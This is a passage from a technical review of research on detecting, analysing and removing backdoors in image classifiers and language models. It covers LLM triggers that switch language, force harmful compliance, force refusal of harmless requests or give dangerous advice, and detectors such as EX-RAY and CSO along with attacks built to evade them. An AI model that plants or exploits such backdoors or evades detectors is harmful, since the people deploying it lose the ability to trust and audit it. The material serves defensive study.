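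The small number of neurons still favours a narrow mechanism over one in which features from all classes contribute equally. On CIFAR-10, the pruning can't have deleted the target class, since losing one of ten equal classes would have lowered accuracy by about ten points instead of 0.4. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, average accuracy can't rule this out as clearly, because the loss of 2.9 points in ResNet-18 is large enough to include a whole class.

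The WaNet result is surprising because a search for small patches doesn't recover a warp. Pruning with the reconstructed trigger still worked almost as well as pruning with the real one, which reduced the attack's success rate to 0.3%. A possible reason is that the patch and the warp affect the early layers differently but reach the target class through some of the same neurons.

A backdoor can also depend on a single direction in the activations, spread across many neurons. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for such directions in transformers that classify images. They took pairs of images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference between their activations. They then changed each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer produce this direction $r$, scaled to length 1:

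$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{T}W$$

If $r$ points along the first of two coordinates, for example, the operation sets the first row of $W$ to zero and leaves the second unchanged. In 33 networks with initial attack success rates of at least 90%, it reduced the average rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was the Blend attack on CIFAR-100. Conversely, when the direction was added to the activations of clean images in one layer, 93.7% of the images were classified as the target class.

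After the trigger's direction was removed, the networks assigned 64.7% of triggered images to their original class on average, compared with 2.1% before. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 84.6%, not far below the 93.9% accuracy on clean images. The trigger therefore leaves most of the source class's features usable, and they favour the source class once the trigger's direction is gone. This contradicts a strong form of cooperation, in which those features would support the target by themselves. Mild cooperation remains possible because the source class would still win under it, but by a smaller margin.

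*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a similar test on ResNet-18, the architecture that Xu and colleagues used most. The test moves the features of clean CIFAR-10 images step by step along the direction of a BadNets trigger. The target's probability was high for every image by the time its features had moved as far as the trigger normally moves them. At 30% to 70% of that distance, the probability varied greatly between images. Some source features apparently resist the change more than others, but the test does not identify them.

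Both experiments need triggered images to calculate the direction. Karayalçin and colleagues state that their method is for analysis and is not a defence.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, removed connections from a small network that classifies computer traffic as malicious or benign. The network had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The highest "time to live" of a connection's data packets normally ranges from 62 to 64, and the trigger set it to 66. They added the trigger to 1% of the data and relabelled the malicious examples in that 1% as benign.

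The method treats a ReLU network as a linear formula for each given input. This works because every neuron is either off or passes on its sum unchanged. Each input feature's contribution to the output is then its value multiplied by a coefficient. An active path is a chain of connections from an input feature to the output through neurons that are on. Interactions between features show up as coefficients that differ from one input to another.

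Høyheim and colleagues used these contributions to divide the traffic that the network considered benign into two groups, one of which consisted entirely of examples with the value 66. They then found the active paths that this group used more than 50 times and deleted the connections through which the suspicious field entered those paths. Accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, while accuracy on malicious traffic without it fell from 91.34% to 90.91%. For a second trigger, which used the highest and lowest time to live together, accuracy on triggered malicious traffic rose from 0% to 90.48%.

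This suggests that the trigger has a dedicated route, at least in a small network where it occupies its own input field. An image trigger shares its input pixels with objects, so cutting the connections from those pixels would also remove information about the objects. Høyheim and colleagues do not report how the network responds to each half of the second trigger alone, so the effects of its two fields may add up or interact. Their method also needs data that contains the trigger, and they acknowledge that it can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting.

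### Detecting a trigger and controlling the output

A feature may respond perfectly to a trigger without influencing the model's output. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Forensics* with language models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word trigger. They trained sparse autoencoders on these models and scored how well individual features separate triggered prompts from translation requests and other ordinary text. They then tested whether features controlled the switch by setting them to zero on triggered prompts and by adding a feature's direction to clean English prompts.

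With one type of autoencoder, the best features for the French trigger had a perfect detection score. Removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched to French by up to 79 percentage points, and adding a single feature caused up to 89% of clean prompts to switch. A second type of autoencoder, trained for the same layer, also had features with a perfect detection score, but removing them reduced switching by at most 6 points, and adding one caused at most 2% of clean prompts to switch. The best values for detection and control sometimes come from different training runs, but the difference between the two types of autoencoder is too large for this to matter much.

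Features of individual attention or feed-forward components often detected the trigger but rarely controlled the language. The useful features were in the residual stream, which carries the combined results of all earlier layers. A statistic that reliably distinguishes triggered from clean inputs may therefore measure only a by-product of the backdoor. This could also be true of the relationship values of Xu and colleagues, who never tested them by changing the features.

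The French backdoor also overlapped with the model's normal mechanisms. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the same family of models with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. Some of the attention heads that processed the trigger also took part in ordinary language selection. This reuse differs from cross-class cooperation because the trigger uses the model's normal machinery for French, which corresponds to the target class's own features. Nothing in the result suggests that the English content of the prompt helps produce French.

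In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for features that different backdoors share. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, demand a password, print a fixed threat, give dangerous advice or misjudge sentiment. For each of three backdoors, they compared the clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activations differed most. Five features appeared on at least two lists.

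They then subtracted each feature's direction on triggered prompts and added it on clean ones, including for backdoors not used to select the features. The table shows three of the five features. The first number is the reduction in attack success after subtracting the feature, and the second is the share of clean prompts that produced the attacker's behaviour after adding it.

| Backdoor not used for selection | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 |
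|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment, weights edited directly | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

A few features have strong effects, but none controls every backdoor. F3459 can cause the wrong sentiment on clean text, but the trigger can also cause it without F3459. F25828 can switch off the dangerous advice but not produce it. The effects were weaker for the backdoor inserted by editing weights directly. The features also did not control a backdoor in which a year in the prompt biases the answers towards one country. Two other features did, both specific to Hebrew text and to Israel.

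Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour, but these could also be features that change with any fine-tuning. They compared the poisoned and clean models on triggered text only, which, in the notation of Zeng and colleagues, measures the weight effect and the interaction together, so such features could appear on the lists for several backdoors. Most of the backdoors used the same fine-tuning technique, and the edited one, which did not, matched the shared features less well. Running both models on clean prompts as well, or including a model fine-tuned on harmless data, would help separate the two explanations.

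They also suppressed the five directions during fine-tuning, before a backdoor could form. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the harmful-request backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% and the sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 9%. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the dangerous-advice backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Overall, the results favour an explanation based on a few influential features, though these seem to be general controls that several triggers can use rather than detectors for one trigger.

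### Links between the trigger and the rest of the image

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) mainly ask in *Xplain* whether a trigger interacts with the ordinary objects in the same picture, which none of these interventions tests. In their opening example, a patch in the top right corner changes a picture's classification from "tree" to "forest", but the same patch in the bottom right corner has no effect. They conclude that moving the patch breaks its links with the pixels of the tree. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to respond to the patch only in the position where it appeared during training. Moving or replacing the tree while leaving the patch in place would distinguish the two explanations, but they do not describe such a test.

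Xplain is a variant of integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a blank baseline into the original image. At each step, integrated gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, then adds up these sensitivities to get the pixel's contribution. It can underestimate important pixels if the output has levelled off along most of the path. Xplain adds random noise at every step and includes the baseline a second time, which is meant to keep the output changing and make the result depend less on the choice of baseline.

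To measure links, it divides each pixel's contribution by the pixel's value and calculates how much variance $R^2$ two of these sensitivities share. The final score for a pair of pixels is

$$\text{similarity} \times R^2 + \text{distance} \times (1 - R^2)$$

where similarity compares the direction of the two sensitivities and distance is the size of the difference between them. The second term makes the score hard to interpret. Two pixels with identical behaviour have a similarity of 1, an $R^2$ of 1 and a distance of 0, so they score 1. Two unrelated pixels with an $R^2$ of 0 and a distance of 5 score 5. A high score can therefore mean that the pixels have nothing to do with each other. Even a high $R^2$ would not establish an interaction, because two pixels of the same sticker can have similar sensitivities while their effects simply add up.

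In the paper's most useful experiment, Kumari and colleagues built in a real interaction by training a network so that two small patches changed the prediction only when both were present. The first patch alone sent 2.42% of the images to the target class, the second alone 3.39%, and both together 98.94%. If the rate without any patch is close to zero, the interaction formula gives 98.94 − 2.42 − 3.39, or about 93 percentage points. With larger patches, the rates were 2.21%, 3.13% and 97.43%.

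They report that Xplain correctly showed the relationship between the two patches and, unlike four other methods, was also accurate when only one was present. The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often each method was right. The experiment shows that a network can learn a strong interaction between two parts of an image when the training data require it. Both parts were planted, however, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary trigger interacts with the features of a tree or a stop sign.

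## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary strong feature

A small pattern can control a network's predictions like a trigger even when nobody has tampered with the network or its training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added a tennis ball to a photograph of a fish, and a classifier trained on the unmodified ImageNet data predicted "tennis ball". Similarly, deer antlers make networks trained on CIFAR-10 classify other animals as deer.

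### The trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj and colleagues also built the opposite case, a planted trigger that looks natural, by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and keeping the correct labels. Adding a hat to an image of another class then pushed the prediction towards "cat". The training set and the resulting network could have been the same if someone had happened to collect many photographs of cats in hats, and then no measurement of the network could reveal whether the hats had been planted.

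Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from the features already in the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples like these, not a proof. Their argument applies to every detector, and attackers can try to violate any assumption the defender makes.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images form separate groups among the internal features | Attackers can design poisoned images that blend in |
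| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | A hat does not have this form |
| Learning the poisoned images does not help the network with clean ones | Clean-label poisoning can violate this |
| Common features, which an attacker can't outnumber, are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few images |

Cross-class cooperation, the explanation of Xu and colleagues, is another such assumption, and clean-label poisoning can violate it too.

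### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They argue that if another feature had a stronger effect, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the weaker, planted trigger.

They define a feature as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it shows cat ears. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin of the labelled class on images with the feature, for networks whose training data included exactly $k$ such images. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

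$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

If the average margin is 1.0 after training on 30 images with the trigger and 1.1 after training on 31, the trigger's strength at 30 images is 0.1. The premise is that, among features that occur in equally many images, the trigger is the strongest when the network trains on a fixed share of those images, usually half.

Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and, for each, trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data. They then estimated how much each training image raises or lowers the margin on every other image. The trigger's estimated effect on an image is the average influence of the poisoned images on it minus that of the clean ones. In seven of the eight settings, this effect separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of 97.0% to 99.9%.

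The exception was a dirty-label attack that poisoned 5% of the data, where the AUC was 60.9%. Half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so many that adding one more made no difference. When the networks were trained on 30% of the data, the AUC rose to 99.3%. The premise therefore has a gap, because a successful attack guarantees only that $g$ rises steeply somewhere between zero and the full number of poisoned images, which may not be where the defender measures it.

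This test also relies on knowing which images are poisoned. Because it does not compare the trigger with other features, it supports the claim that the trigger is strong, but not that it is the strongest. In a second test, which is closer to the premise, Khaddaj and colleagues searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, without knowing which images were poisoned. The resulting scores had AUCs of 74.4% to 95.5%. They deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the training set, or a fifth in the setting that had failed, and trained new networks. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 10.7–75.6% to 83.1–85.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. However, an older defence based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better in six of the eight settings, so these results do not favour the strongest-feature premise in particular.

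Every data set, even a clean one, has a strongest feature. The premise can therefore help identify which feature to suspect, but not whether an attack took place. The method also requires the training data, which people who download a trained network usually don't have.

### Natural vulnerabilities in clean models

The testers in the TrojAI programme suspected that features like the tennis ball were causing false positives. They first called such weaknesses "natural trojans" but later preferred "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent. To find candidates, they listed the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. Reese and colleagues report that these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and that the other three rounds had one or two such models each.

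The testers then compared the candidates' settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In some rounds, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses slightly altered inputs to make a model more robust. In Round 5, half of the candidates had been trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven data sets. But many clean models with similar settings caused no trouble, so these patterns do not establish a cause.

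A more direct test was to search the Round 11 models, which classify artificial traffic signs, for patches that act like triggers. Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the patch became the main object in the picture. Patches about as large as the planted triggers, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, were more informative. In backdoored models, some of these had success rates above 80%. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these successful patches led to the same class as that trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. Apart from these rediscoveries, results were similar for clean and backdoored models, and no patch of this size exceeded 80%. The planted triggers almost always reached 100%.

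Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, and that they did not distort the programme's scores. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because only one clean model in Round 11 had fooled at least half of the teams, so there were hardly any false positives that natural vulnerabilities could have caused. Round 3, which also used images and had 11 such models, would have been a better test.

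The testers also looked for shortcuts in satellite images. A classifier that learns to associate playing fields with schools may mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school, and the base's owners could build a pitch to cause this mistake. The testers trained a vision transformer on a public collection of over a million satellite images and checked whether its error rate for a class changed with the time of day, month, location or cloud cover. They divided each difference in error rates by the size expected from chance, where a result above 2 is usually considered notable. For military facilities, the result was 14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock compared with all others, and 15.5 for images from between 30 and 60 degrees east.

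Reese and colleagues tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, but this alone can hardly produce such large values. A more serious problem is that the analysis treats time, place and weather as independent. If most images taken at 8 o'clock come from one region, the time of day may have no effect of its own. They leave open whether backdoor detectors flag models with such shortcuts.

### Detectors that fit their reference models too closely

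A false positive can also come from the detector. The TrojAI testers ran the detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's Round 3 detectors did well on Round 3 models but poorly on those from Rounds 2 and 4. Other teams' detectors did better on models from other rounds, and some improved from round to round.

Overfitting also occurred within a single round. In Round 4, several of one team's early submissions scored very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test models. A later version did worse on the training models but better on the test models. The teams had apparently not adapted their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions, since their scores were not much worse on a further set of held-out models.

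Many detectors worked well across architectures and data sets but were very sensitive to a model's learning rate, training time and accuracy. These factors are unrelated to tampering, so an unusual score may mean only that the suspicious model was trained with different settings from the reference models.

### Comparing the trigger with the difference between two classes

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) try to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones by the features the triggers use. In a clean ImageNet network, they found a patch that resembled the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. With this patch, the network classified 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos. They reason that a natural trigger imitates features that distinguish the target class from the source class, while a planted trigger usually introduces other features.

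EX-RAY needs another detector to find a candidate trigger first. It then examines a late layer of the network in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of the source and target classes, also swap the predictions.
2. Find the corresponding set for source-class images with and without the candidate trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, the trigger counts as natural.

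Each set is a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for every neuron, where intermediate values mean that a neuron's activations are mixed instead of fully exchanged. If $M_1$ is the mask for the two classes and $M_2$ the mask for the trigger, the overlap is large enough when

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i}, \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

for a threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A trigger also counts as natural if each mask can do the other's job on more than 80% of the images. EX-RAY clears a network if all its candidate triggers are natural.

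Suppose a classifier distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs with one neuron for octagons and one for numerals. A patch that imitates numerals activates the numeral neuron, so the overlap is complete and the patch counts as natural. A sticker that activates only a separate neuron has no overlap and counts as planted.

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on TrojAI models. The first stage was Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a detector that searches for triggers. The table gives the share of backdoored models found and, after the slash, the share of clean models flagged.

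| Models and trigger | ABS alone | ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 92% / 39% | 72% / 3% |
| Round 2, image filter | 94% / 53% | 74% / 6% |
| Round 3, polygon | 93% / 41% | 79% / 9% |
| Round 3, image filter | 85% / 66% | 59% / 8% |
| Round 4, polygon | 96% / 70% | 73% / 11% |
| Round 4, image filter | 92% / 75% | 67% / 9% |

EX-RAY removed at least 78% of the false positives, but it also dismissed 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. Liu and colleagues understate this loss when they call it small. On the programme's hidden test models, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in Round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4. These results are more convincing than those in the table because the team tuned its settings on other models.

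EX-RAY's errors show where its premise fails. In one clean network, the two classes were so similar that almost any small change could turn one into the other, and the patch that ABS found did not resemble the features that distinguish them. In one backdoored network, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and a red border was among the main differences between the two classes, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural.

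An attacker can create such an overlap deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored network whose internal activations for triggered images resembled those of the target class. EX-RAY could still detect it, but only with settings that also flagged 20% of the clean networks. A stronger version of the attack raised the share of clean networks flagged to 65%, but lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

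The effect of adversarial training is unclear. The programme introduced it in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and Liu and colleagues found fewer false positives in that round than in Round 2 for triggers of the same size. But Reese and colleagues found that the clean models that most teams misjudged tended to have undergone the strongest adversarial training. Adversarial training may remove some natural triggers but also make clean models harder to recognise as clean.

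### Suppressing a class's own features

EX-RAY checks a trigger after a detector has found it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) uses a similar idea during the search. Many detectors calculate a score for each class and look for an outlier. But a class with very distinctive features can score highly in a clean network, or hide the target class in a backdoored one. The paper's method, CSO, therefore suppresses each class's ordinary features before calculating its score.

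Suppose a linear final layer gives octagon, numerals and sticker weights of 3, 0 and 0 for "stop", and 0, 2 and 2 for the target class, "speed limit". If the detector searches for the input of length 1 that gives each class its highest logit, it finds logits of 3 for "stop" and about 2.8 for "speed limit", so the target doesn't stand out. If the search for each class must avoid that class's own features, "stop" loses the octagon and drops to 0, while "speed limit" loses the numerals but keeps 2 from the sticker.

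Yang and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers, assuming that a clean class's weights are a sum of its own training images. Ordinary training also subtracts features of other classes, so the scores of clean classes should shrink but may not vanish. The proof also doesn't distinguish the trigger from cross-class cooperation. If the octagon had also gained a weight of 1 for "speed limit", it would remain after the suppression along with the sticker and raise the score from 2 to 2.2.

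In a deep network, the defender uses a few clean images, usually ten per class, to learn which late-layer features the network needs to recognise each class. The defender then penalises similarity to these features when searching for a high score. Yang and colleagues added this penalty to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse and the margin method MM-BD. The table shows how often MM-BD was correct on CIFAR-10 networks. For a backdoored network, a correct result includes identifying the right target.

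| Networks | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets, all source classes | 82% | 92% |
| BadNets, one source class | 66% | 96% |
| BadNets, one source class, mixed labels | 40% | 70% |
| Label-consistent | 30% | 76% |
| WaNet, all source classes | 90% | 88% |
| WaNet, one source class | 0% | 20% |
| Reduced colours (Bpp), one source class | 0% | 36% |

The "mixed labels" attack adds the trigger to some images of the remaining classes but keeps their correct labels. This is the usual way to make a trigger source-specific, and it made the backdoor harder to detect. Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rates that still produced effective backdoors, which explains why MM-BD did worse here than in its original tests.

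The improvements are large for most attacks, but the test sets were small, with ten clean networks and ten backdoored ones per attack. Each detector ran five times on every network, but a difference of ten percentage points can still come from a single network. CSO also did not solve the false-positive problem for every detector. With Neural Cleanse on a set of 40 ImageNet classes, the false-positive rate fell only from 90% to 72%.

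Yang and colleagues then built a trigger from the target class's own features by blending random pieces of a dog's face into images of other classes and labelling the results "dog". MM-BD with CSO still detected the backdoor in at least 90% of trials, even with strong blending. It detected only 40% when the attack trained the network to hide internal differences between clean and triggered images, but MM-BD alone detected none.

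They also measured how closely images match the target class's own features near the end of the network, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Attack | Other classes, no trigger | Other classes, with trigger | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Label-consistent | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image) | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
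| Reduced colours (Bpp) | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The BadNets, WaNet and label-consistent triggers did not make images more similar to the target class's ordinary features. The small decreases in similarity mean little, because similarity is measured relative to the total size of an image's features, so a strong trigger feature can lower it by itself. The input-aware and Bpp triggers moved images much closer to the target class. EX-RAY and CSO's assumption that a planted trigger uses different features from the target class therefore fits some attacks better than others.

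### Different triggers for the same backdoor

A trigger found by a search may look nothing like the planted one. In the TrojAI patch tests, one patch on a traffic sign had the same effect as a planted image filter. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* examines such alternative triggers systematically. It defines the backdoor's direction as the average shift in an image's features that the original trigger causes. Its search then changes a clean image so that the network predicts the target class and the image's features move in that direction.

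The search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range. On backdoored ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, it succeeded for 92% to 100% of the images, depending on the attack. Two repair methods reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 7% and 21%, but new alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. A defender who tests only the original trigger would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

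The success rates alone do not prove that these changes use the backdoor. An ordinary search for the target class, without the direction, succeeded about as often on the unrepaired networks. Such searches can also succeed on clean networks, so the success rates of 63% to 87% are evidence of a surviving backdoor only to the extent that the same search succeeds less often on a network that never had one.

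The finding still suggests examining the direction in feature space as well as the trigger. Two patterns that look different but shift the features in the same way belong to the same backdoor, and a repair has to remove the network's response to that shift. However, the direction alone is not enough to tell whether it was planted. Every accurate classifier has ordinary directions that lead from one class to another, such as the difference between the average features of stop signs and speed-limit signs. The defender would still have to compare the suspicious direction with these ordinary ones, as EX-RAY does with sets of neurons.

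### How often a flagged model is poisoned

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about most of the models it flags. The weight-outlier test for polygon triggers finds 98% of poisoned models and flags 3.8% of clean ones. If 1 model in 100 were poisoned, then among 10,000 models the test would flag 98 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 376 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 21% of the 474 flagged models would be poisoned.

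This problem is hard to see in test collections because so many of their models are poisoned. The Round 2 training set, for example, had 552 clean and 552 poisoned models. The table uses the Round 2 polygon results for ABS and EX-RAY to show the share of flagged models that are poisoned under each condition.

| Detector | Half of all models poisoned | 1 in 100 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 70% | 2% |
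| ABS with EX-RAY | 95% | 17% |
| 98% detection, 3.8% false positives | 96% | 21% |

Suppose 1 in 100 models is poisoned and a detector catches 98% of the poisoned ones. For half of the models it flags to be poisoned, it can flag only about 1% of clean models. Testing 100 new clean networks isn't enough to confirm a rate that low, because even if the detector flags none of them, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Xu and colleagues tested 100 clean networks per data set, but used the same networks to set their threshold.

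If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a model flagged by both would have an 87% chance of being poisoned. But the TrojAI candidates were clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged, so different detectors often make the same mistakes, and the real chance would be lower. A negative result is not conclusive either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can design some backdoors to leave no detectable trace in the weights.
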